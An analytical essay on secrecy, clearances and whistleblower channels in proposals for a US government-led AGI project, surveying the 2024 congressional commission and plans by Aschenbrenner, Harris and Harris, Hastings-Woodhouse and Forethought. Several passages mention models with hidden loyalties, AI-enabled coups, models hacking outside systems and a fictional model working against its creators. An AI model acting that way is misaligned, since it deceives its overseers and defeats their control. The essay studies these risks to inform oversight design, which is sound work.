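# Secrecy and dissent arrangements in proposals for a government-led AGI project

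## Background: AGI, classified work and reporting wrongdoing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, a US congressional commission, several researchers and a growing number of commentators have proposed or predicted that the federal government will lead its development. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that produced the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) shows how common the comparison has become, citing the commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" and the energy secretary's description of the current AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

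A government-led AGI project is an effort to build AGI that the state directs, whether it owns the developers or works through private contractors. Much of the work would probably be secret, and the people doing it would owe the government a duty of silence, which would make misuse by those in charge harder to report. Misuse here means unlawful or unauthorized use of the project's AI by those who control it, including use to gain or keep power. For example, an official might have the model search for compromising material on judges, or might secretly order engineers to train a version that obeys one person ahead of the lawful chain of command. In both cases the AI does what its operators want, so tests for faulty or disobedient models could miss the problem.

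### Who builds frontier AI now

Private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. The heads of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release them. Gibbons compares this concentration of responsibility to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. So even without a government takeover, employees may become the only ones who can see how people use the strongest AI.

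Press coverage up to early December 2026 shows no single US government project to build AGI, though a classified one could exist without any coverage. The nearest thing by name is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy that does not build AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described the Force's first official meeting on October 15, which opened a review period that runs to mid-February 2027. The director of national intelligence chairs the Force. Members agreed to commission a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules.

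### From customer to owner

State involvement in AI comes in degrees, and the United States already occupies several of them at once.

In the lightest form of government involvement, the government is a customer. It buys access to a company's models on terms that both sides accept, and its main leverage is the threat to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon already uses commercial frontier models this way. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published in October, describes a bill that would require the secretary of defense to write new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The government would then know somewhat more about what it is buying.

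The government can also fund research and share in it. The largest current example is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, under which federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to using AI across 278 research projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The mission applies AI to science, which is different from a state program to build AGI.

Officials also try to steer what companies do with their own models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed in September 2026, relies on self-regulation, and its promised controls include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super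 Intelligence Force* (2026). Still, the arrangement may not be entirely voluntary. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the Force's leaders, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

A government can also become a shareholder. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity. Five percent of the ordinary shares would bring in money but very little control. A board seat or a special share with veto rights would give the government more control.

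The president can also compel private industry to serve national defense under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law. The DPA made the news in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, the subject of *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

Nationalization, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, is the most far-reaching option and so far only a demand. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs.

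In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines the extreme case in which the government centralizes AGI development under its direct control, and points out that it might do so without nationalizing any company, for instance by using the Defense Production Act to monopolize the computing power that training requires. Lawyers dispute whether the act permits this. The form of control matters a good deal to staff because it determines whether they are federal employees or work for a contractor, and the law on reporting wrongdoing treats those groups differently.

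Secrecy also occurs short of the far end of the range. In August 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working together on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### How the government keeps information secret

Classified information is information that the government has restricted because its release could harm national security. Presidents have set most of the rules by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, set three levels according to the harm that officials expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. It allowed officials to classify scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, which could easily include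 the design of a powerful model or the results of its tests. But it applied only to information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. A company's private research therefore falls outside the system until it meets one of those conditions, and officials can classify more of the work as the government moves from customer toward owner. The order also forbade officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking. An employee who suspects them of doing so can challenge the classification but must obey it in the meantime.

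A security clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. An agency decides whether to grant one after investigators check the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and other matters. Clearances go only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions, which would be awkward for the AI industry because it recruits worldwide. The agency can later suspend or withdraw a clearance. For someone whose job requires one, that is close to dismissal, so a hostile manager has a way to punish a complaint without firing the person who made it.

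Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance sees only what their own task requires, and must also have signed a secrecy agreement. For example, an engineer who keeps a training cluster running needs to know when the next job starts and how much power it will draw, but not what the finished model is for. The rule appeals to security officers because a spy or a careless employee can give away only what they have seen.

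A compartment is a separately controlled body of classified information, open only to people on its access list. To join the list, a person must be "read in", or formally admitted, usually with a briefing and another signature. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list has no right to see the contents and may not know that the compartment exists. Two people who share an office can belong to different compartments and be legally barred from discussing their contents with each other. Compartments can also keep information from people responsible for oversight, if nobody has read them in.

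### Dissent, protected disclosure and leak

People might call an engineer on a government AGI project a "whistleblower" for at least three different acts, and the law treats these acts very differently.

Suppose the engineer tells the project's leaders that the safety tests on a new model are too weak to justify the next training run. This is dissent, a disagreement about a judgment in which everyone may be acting lawfully and in good faith. Some agencies have a dissent channel, an internal procedure through which staff can contest a policy or technical decision and get an answer.

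Now suppose the engineer finds logs showing that a senior official has used the model to compile files on political opponents, and takes them to the agency's inspector general (IG), an internal official who investigates waste, abuse and illegality and reports to Congress. This can be a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation, although retaliation may still happen. Protection depends on both what the report says and who receives it. The engineer may not be protected for giving a true account of a crime to the wrong person, or for complaining to the right person about mere bad judgment.

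If the logs are classified and the engineer sends them to a newspaper instead of the inspector general, that is a leak. The engineer may face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public deserved to know.

Federal employees can sometimes lawfully give unclassified information to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut marshals from flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. In a project where nearly every document carries a classification marking, employees would have almost nothing they could lawfully take to the press.

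Treating dissent and reporting wrongdoing as the same act leads to poorly designed channels. A dissent channel that ends with the project's leadership may work well for an argument about test results. When the leadership is the problem, that channel is useless or harmful, because it gives the complaint and the complainant's name to the person accused. A channel for reporting illegality may not cover a decision that is reckless but legal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends both an internal dissent channel and stronger whistleblower protections, which suggests that neither can replace the other.

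### Why staff may be the only witnesses

Many outsiders can catch a private AI company in wrongdoing today. Customers notice odd behavior in its products, outside evaluators test some of its models, people it harms can sue, and reporters find employees willing to talk. Basu recounts that on the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Mills's account of the unreleased models depended on sources who knew about the internal debates.

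A classified project would lose most of this outside scrutiny. It might have no customers outside the government. Auditors would need clearances and a place on the right access lists, which the project's leaders might control. Courts hear only cases that someone brings, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence on the ground that it contains state secrets. An insider who talked to the press, as Mills's sources did, could be committing a crime.

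Hastings-Woodhouse observes that when dangerous capabilities emerge, the technical teams who work directly with the models will know first. This is less certain for misuse, because an official with direct access to a finished model might not need an engineer's help. But someone still has to remove a safeguard, allocate the computing power or maintain the logs, and those people might notice the misuse. Congressional committees and inspectors general can investigate, but they need a reason to, and in a secret program that reason will often have to come from someone inside it.

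Current federal plans do little for employees who want to report government officials. According to Stan, the reporting system that Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). That system would carry information from companies to officials, so employees would need another way to report the officials themselves.

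Secrecy has a serious purpose here, so a government AGI project can't simply do without it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run. A government that took AGI seriously would want to guard the weights closely, and some of the people guarding them might see something that Congress or a court ought to know about. The question is whether any proposal for a government AGI project gives those witnesses a lawful way to report it to someone who can act and who does not answer to the people they accuse.

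## The 2024 congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The best-known official call for a government AGI project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000. Its mandate, given in the introductory pages of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on how trade with China affects national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose the members. For example, Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, thanked Senator Mitch McConnell for a 2009 appointment. The commission holds hearings, receives classified briefings and publishes an annual report. It can't fund programs, write rules or give orders to agencies, and Congress can ignore its advice.

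The 2024 report made 32 recommendations. The commissioners named ten as the most important and listed the one on AGI first. All twelve voted for the report, but that is weak evidence of how strongly each member supported any one recommendation. The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, who told Axios (2025) about proposing it to his colleagues. The commission heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings that year. None was announced as a hearing on AGI, and the closest was a February hearing on emerging technologies in general.

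### What the commission asked Congress to do

The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report. It is the first in the chapter's list and consists of one short paragraph with two bullet points. The commissioners wrote that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. "Acquiring" could mean that the government would build the system itself, pay companies to develop it, or buy a finished one. The commissioners named no lead agency, budget or deadline, and did not specify who would own the result.

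The commission suggested two concrete steps. The first was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company that builds a data center for the government risks losing its customer long before the building has paid for itself. A multiyear contract reduces that risk. Broad authority would also give officials a lot of discretion over which companies to pay and for what.

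The second step was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority levels for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. The commissioners didn't define the ecosystem, which might cover only advanced chips or also include cooling systems and power equipment.

Neither step requires the government to take over a company. Kuiken told Axios that the program would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had both worked through contracts with industry. He is right about the history. DuPont, for instance, built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford on a government-owned site. But a program on this model could be anything from a very large purchase order to government laboratories with company staff. In most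 versions the engineers would work for contractors rather than the government.

The definition of the goal is also unclear. The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A model that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first half of this definition and fail the second. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quoted a version with "usurp" in place of "surpass". Officials running a crash program need to know when they have finished, and this definition would let them argue that they hadn't. That could matter a great deal if Congress granted special powers, or accepted unusual secrecy, only until the race was won.

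### Nothing on secrecy or complaints

The commissioners proposed no rules for handling the program's secrets or its employees' complaints, such as provisions on classification, security clearances, inspectors general or whistleblowers. Their recommendation also sets no limits on who could use AGI or for what, and doesn't require the executive branch to report to Congress on the work. The chapter's long discussion of AI, which covers chips, cloud computing, data, models and military uses, doesn't return to AGI.

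Some of the relevant words appear elsewhere in the report, but in other contexts. "Oversight" in the technology chapter mainly concerns Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. "Classified" describes briefings the commissioners received, an annex to their report, and an assessment of China's war preparations that they wanted from the intelligence agencies.

Some of the commission's ten key recommendations include a duty to report to Congress, but the one for an AGI program includes nothing similar. The commissioners wanted the Commerce Department to send congressional committees the details of certain export licenses within 30 days of granting them. They also wanted the director of national intelligence to complete the assessment of China within 180 days and brief Congress on it, so secrecy did not prevent a reporting duty in that case.

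In its report's introduction, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that China has "few remaining avenues for dissent" and a political system that demands absolute loyalty to one leader. The commission therefore considered it unlikely that anyone could dissuade Xi Jinping from actions that risk a catastrophic conflict. This is a good argument for dissent channels wherever a few people control something dangerous, but the commission did not apply it to the AGI program it was proposing for the U.S. government.

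Kuiken said of the program's design, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." That leaves the design of any reporting channel to the officials whom staff might need to report. One could defend the omission by noting that Congress would still have to write the law, and that existing rules on secrets and whistleblowers would apply unless Congress changed them.

Axios also asked whether humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would choose American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That preference doesn't address the risk that an American official could use AGI against American democracy.

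### Was China racing?

On the day the commission released its report, Tong quoted commissioner Jacob Helberg in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans must take this extremely seriously. He argued more broadly that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power.

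The report contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but this evidence doesn't show that China has decided to build AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited a 2017 government plan to make the country a world leader by 2030, an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led semiconductor investment since 2014, and about 50 companies developing AI models. It also described Chinese military contracts for autonomous vehicles and surveillance. The full report is nearly 800 pages long and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations.

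Much of the chapter describes China's weaknesses as a competitor. The commissioners judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They cited Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who put Chinese firms at least two years behind American ones, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, who complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. They also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back.

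Critics pointed out the missing evidence as soon as the report appeared. They observed that the 2017 plan aimed to grow China's AI industry to one trillion yuan by 2030, which looks like ordinary industrial policy. They compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. They also found mistakes in the technology chapter, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model".

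The mistakes are embarrassing, but someone can muddle the names of chatbots and still be right about Chinese strategy. The missing evidence is more serious, because the commissioners study China for a living and had every reason to publish proof of a race if they had it. They may have put some in the classified annex, where the public can't check it. Chinese leaders could also have secretly decided to race, and a plan from 2017 is a weak guide to what they wanted in 2024.

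Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it had pulled ahead. According to The Washington Times (2024), he warned at a hearing on the report that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". This is an argument for insurance. It doesn't depend on knowing whether China is ahead, because even a modest chance of a permanent loss can justify a large effort to prevent it.

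A lot depends on the word "perpetual". The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies stole the design. The leader's advantage might grow this time if AGI sped up its own improvement, but the commissioners didn't make that case in their report. Another problem is that the insurance argument would justify a race whatever China is doing. If Chinese leaders had not yet decided to pursue AGI, a public American sprint might persuade them to start.

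Later work by the commission's own staff suggests that the United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal. In *Two Loops*, which the commission published in March, Luong (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasted it with the Chinese idea of "general AI". The Chinese term covers systems with broad abilities, and China's policy on it emphasizes uses such as raising factory productivity over rivaling human cognition. Luong argued that China hopes to lead by spreading cheap, open models through its economy and using the resulting data to improve them. The paper left open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because American export controls limit its access to chips.

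Luong also found that Chinese developers had dramatically narrowed the gap with American ones during 2025, so the two-year lag given in the 2024 report is out of date. This strengthens Kuiken's warning about surprises, but it doesn't show that Helberg was right about China's intentions, because a country can get close to AGI without organizing a national program to reach it.

### The dispute over the Manhattan Project comparison

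The commission's choice of the Manhattan Project as a model has attracted as much criticism as its evidence. Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies misdirect AI policy because the two technologies do harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon causes destruction directly, on a leader's order, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI comes later, when people use a released model for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose tool that users can keep improving. Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with these threats, which is hard to reconcile with a program "dedicated to racing".

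Secrecy would weaken part of this objection, because if the government kept its AGI classified and never released it, there would be less danger from public users. But the system would then be more like a nuclear arsenal, with a few people deciding how to use it, so the worry about concentrated authority would apply in full. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. The commission proposed no similar checks on AGI, though anyone who takes the nuclear comparison seriously should want them.

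Another objection is that private companies already have most of the talent, intellectual property and money in AI. Poneman (2024) made this point in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, shortly before the commission reported, and argued that it is too late for governments to monopolize the technology. In 1942 the Army did not have to take over atomic bomb development from competing firms with customers and shareholders, but a government that wanted to lead AGI development today would have to hire, persuade or force such firms.

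The history of the Manhattan Project also supports some caution about races. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fear of a German bomb drove the American work, although Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. German experts thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans were racing a rival that had dropped out, and their haste brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

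The best reply is that the commissioners meant the comparison more modestly, as a call for a program with wartime urgency and a great deal of money. Kuiken mentioned Apollo alongside the Manhattan Project. As for Germany, American leaders could not have known what Hitler had decided, and the consequences of guessing wrong would have been enormous. I think most people in their position would have started the project too, but continuing to race after the German threat had faded is harder to defend.

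If the commission wanted only money and urgency, Apollo would have been the better model because it ran largely in public. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, congressional committees held hearings, and Thomas Baron, a former inspector for the company that built the spacecraft, testified about poor workmanship. By contrast, most members of the wartime Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what they were paying for, and secrecy suppressed dissent among the scientists, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The commission invited that kind of secrecy by choosing the Manhattan Project as its model, but did not argue for it.

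### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have acted on the proposal. In February 2025 Axios reported that the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and administration officials while Congress was busy with a budget bill. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up. Nearly two years later, no publicly known program matches the commission's description.

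The "Manhattan Project" slogan has been more successful than the proposal itself. The energy secretary adopted it within three months of the report, and people in Washington still use it. Officials can use the slogan without asking Congress for a law, but a law would have given lawmakers the chance to add an inspector general or a protected way to report misuse.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was less open about part of its advice in its 2025 report, which put its second key recommendation, on advanced technology competition, in a classified annex. The public can't tell whether the recommendation concerns AGI or includes any protection for the people who would work on it.

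## What other plans for a government AGI project say about secrecy and reporting

The congressional commission left the design of its program to the executive branch. Other authors have proposed more detailed designs, and a few have considered the people who would staff such a project. An employee who sees misuse needs to know who controls the project, how much secrecy it requires, who inside it will hear an objection, and whom they may lawfully tell outside it. Most of the plans give more detail on control and secrecy than on how employees could object or report misuse.

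### Forecasts and recommendations

Some of these papers predict what the government will do, while others recommend what it should do. A paper can predict harsh secrecy without recommending it.

The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The chapter presents its main claim as descriptive, but it also argues that a government project is the only sane option. The forecast's deadline has not yet passed.

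Other researchers expect "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually gain control of AI companies through measures such as inspections, clearance requirements and board seats. They think a full takeover is unlikely because the industry is too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy. They too are making a forecast, and they say they are not advocating any of the measures.

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, the government becomes more involved with the company, and an employee leaks a memo about its most advanced model.

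*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) explains how the government should run an AGI project, but doesn't insist that it start one. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for the report, including intelligence professionals, researchers at AI companies and constitutional lawyers. They redacted many passages, including part of their advice on what to do with researchers who fail the security checks.

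Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but recommends safeguards in case it does. The research group Forethought is more skeptical. In a 2024 essay on whether there should be a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that centralizing would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* advised governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any centralized project resistant to coups.

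### Who would be in charge

In most of these plans, civil servants would not build AGI themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading companies might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would form the core team.

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own an AGI project. They concluded that if one department oversaw it, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted thought the government would be bad at running the work day to day, so Harris and Harris suggest a public-private partnership. Officials would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and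 the integrity of the chain of command.

After the leak in AI 2027, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee that includes both government employees and company leaders. The government gains a large share of control without buying the company.

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines the most centralized arrangement but would also place the strongest formal check on it. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the power to approve or block the training of larger models and some internal uses of finished ones. The board would have the same access to data centers, information and personnel as on-site contractors, so project leaders couldn't shut it out by controlling the access lists.

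Yet the board would have little power over misuse, so an official could still misuse a model that had passed every safety review. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses of AI to others, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful.

### What staff would give up

Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers to face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". They would work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling the most sensitive intelligence. These restrictions are meant to prevent espionage. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect American model weights if China made stealing them its top intelligence priority.

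Harris and Harris describe similar measures in more detail. Investigators would ask about relatives' locations and past travel, then check the answers against other sources. The project would continuously monitor employees' communications and might require them to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the measures violate privacy and slow research, but consider them basic security for anything that could produce weapons of mass destruction.

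The threat of theft is serious enough to justify much of this secrecy. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a vulnerability that would have let any employee copy model weights from the company's servers undetected, and said it went unaddressed for months after someone reported it. Security that poor would make a government project's work easy to steal.

A system for catching spies can also expose people who report wrongdoing. A security office that reads employees' messages and inspects their phones may learn that someone has contacted a lawyer or a congressional committee. If that office answers to the official whom the employee is reporting, the employee has no confidential way to ask for advice.

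One proposal in the report would make retaliation easier. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let AI companies hire and dismiss people based on new private-sector background checks, so that the companies can avoid wrongful-termination lawsuits. They are trying to keep spies out, and the existing clearance process is slow. But a manager who wanted to remove a critic could cite the background check, and the critic might be unable to contest it in court, so any such order would need to include an independent appeal.

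The forecast restrictions on leaving are also worrying. Resignation is the simplest form of dissent, and it can inform outsiders even if the person who resigns reveals no secrets. Harris and Harris themselves cite departures of senior technical staff as a sign that OpenAI had not kept its promise to devote substantial computing power to research on controlling AI. If a project prevented people from leaving, outsiders would lose that signal. Forecasters of soft nationalization also mention limits on researchers' foreign travel and on later work for organizations tied to rival states, though neither would stop someone from quitting.

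In AI 2027, a fictional scenario, security and dissent conflict more directly. As OpenBrain tightens its security, it sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, fearing that they might become whistleblowers. This reasoning is plausible, since a security officer may see someone with strong moral objections to the work as likely to leak.

Harris and Harris also want the project's data centers far from cities, partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details. They also urge the United States to commit to as much transparency and democratic oversight as it can, which they think would win allies' trust. The two aims are compatible only if cleared overseers can see what the public can't.

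### Who could object from inside

Aschenbrenner relies heavily on existing institutions to protect against abuse. He argues that courts, laws and the norm that generals refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Refusing an order is different from reporting it. A general who receives an illegal order knows what it is, but an engineer may see only an unusual job on a computing cluster, and declining to run it won't alert anyone who can investigate. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace much of that help. If AI systems do the work, there may be no general in a position to refuse. Forethought also worries about models with hidden loyalties, which would serve one person while appearing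 to serve the institution.

Harris and Harris recount that Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and that OpenAI later fired him for allegedly leaking sensitive information. Whatever the true reason for the firing, other employees could easily conclude that writing such a memo would put their jobs at risk.

To make objections safer, Harris and Harris recommend strong whistleblower protections for researchers whose assessments differ from their managers', and a "duty to report" so that problems don't stay hidden. They also suggest appointing an official with deep technical expertise to judge the risks of losing control of the AI and report directly to project leadership. The oversight team would talk to researchers constantly instead of receiving all its information through executives.

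A duty to report could help a nervous employee, who could say that the rules required them to speak up. But employees would need to be able to choose whom they report to, or the duty could force them to warn the person they suspect.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would give junior staff more power than any of the others. A technical employee who suspected an imminent and extreme danger could halt a training run through a designated contact. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it paused, perhaps beginning with a written justification within the hour, and the board would make the final decision. The idea is modeled on the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line. A spy or saboteur could abuse the power, but the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

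Employees could also use a dissent procedure, with a representative to help them stay anonymous. The power to halt training would do little to stop misuse of a finished model, because the model would keep running.

The Manhattan Project shows why objectors need more than a hearing. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that many other scientists disagreed with the panel and set out their objections in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition. The government used the bomb anyway. Elected leaders were entitled to make that decision, so a dissent channel can't guarantee that dissenters will win. But the handling of a reported crime should not depend on whether the leadership finds the report persuasive.

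### Who outside could be told

Harris and Harris repeatedly heard that AI companies filter what they tell the government. Some researchers wanted to share their concerns with officials, but their employers wouldn't allow it. Harris and Harris therefore want national security decision-makers to have trusted channels for hearing from technical staff, including whistleblowers, without going through company executives.

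This would help if a company were hiding a dangerous test result, but it would do much less for an employee who had seen a government official misuse the AI, because the reports would go to the government. Harris and Harris do warn that a political appointee overseeing the project for four years "might end up wielding more power than any leader in history". They suggest independent approval for major decisions and a way to check the instructions that people give to the most dangerous models.

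Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that reports could go to a more independent recipient, a special inspector general with technical expertise, like those Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank rescue. Inspectors general can demand agency records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblowers' disclosures. If the project were a defense contract, it might also fall under the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office reports its findings to Congress twice a year.

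This plan still gives misuse little attention. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the special inspector general mainly to examine how well the project manages risk, and says that concentration of power is outside the report's scope. But Hastings-Woodhouse does list an "internal coup" among the crises that planners should prepare for, and says that stopping one might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Either response would depend on someone learning of the plot in time. Military intervention would also be unreliable if the plotter were the president, who commands the armed forces.

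Forethought's coup report comes closest to treating misuse as the central problem. It recommends that governments build the capacity to oversee frontier AI in both the executive branch and the legislature. Legislative oversight is essential when the executive itself is suspected of misuse. Even a committee with good technical staff, though, would depend on insiders for leads and would need the legal right to hear from them.

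Aschenbrenner also expects Congress to play a role, partly because of the trillions of dollars involved and partly to provide checks and balances. Control over spending would give lawmakers leverage, but they won't necessarily learn from a budget request how officials are using the AI.

In AI 2027, outsiders learn from a memo leaked to a newspaper that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its creators. The resulting outcry leads the White House to create the Oversight Committee. Officials also consider replacing the company's chief executive, but give up after employees protest. If the memo was classified, whoever leaked it took a great risk. Evidence that operators were misusing an obedient AI might be harder to find than evidence that an AI was disobeying them, and the White House might be less eager to respond if its own people were involved.

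### The case for state control

The main argument for state control is that private control is already dangerous. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be able to overthrow the government. Voters can't remove a chief executive. Harris and Harris quote a researcher who called the head of one leading AI company power-hungry and willing to trade away national security for a better chance of controlling superintelligence. Most of the others they asked about this executive generally agreed, but the accusations are anonymous and outsiders can't check them.

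Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that around the start of March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Altman added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. He was making a passing remark, not proposing a plan, and his reported comments don't address how anyone would hold the government accountable.

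Ackerman believes companies set their own safety standards too low. In the October column, Ackerman objects that Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), rejects any rescue of AI investors and describes the industry as "embedding itself within the Security State". That embedding is a good reason to worry about private contractors with access to government secrets. But a seized company could become even more deeply embedded in the security agencies, unless Congress gave it to a civilian body and limited what officials could classify.

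Other supporters want something closer to a public utility. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that public ownership could align AI models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the stock of the major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further.

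These proposals show that public ownership doesn't require secrecy. A publicly owned AI company could publish its test results and answer questions from Congress in open session. The government could also classify much of a private contractor's work without owning any of the company. Someone who wants democratic control of AI should therefore ask about secrecy separately from ownership.

### The case against state control

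Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes an alternative in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Host governments would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom argues that this would divide power between corporation and state, and keep the work in civil society, where there is more transparency than in a project "run by the security state".

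The Manhattan Project was hidden from most of Congress, which supports the worry about secrecy. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died.

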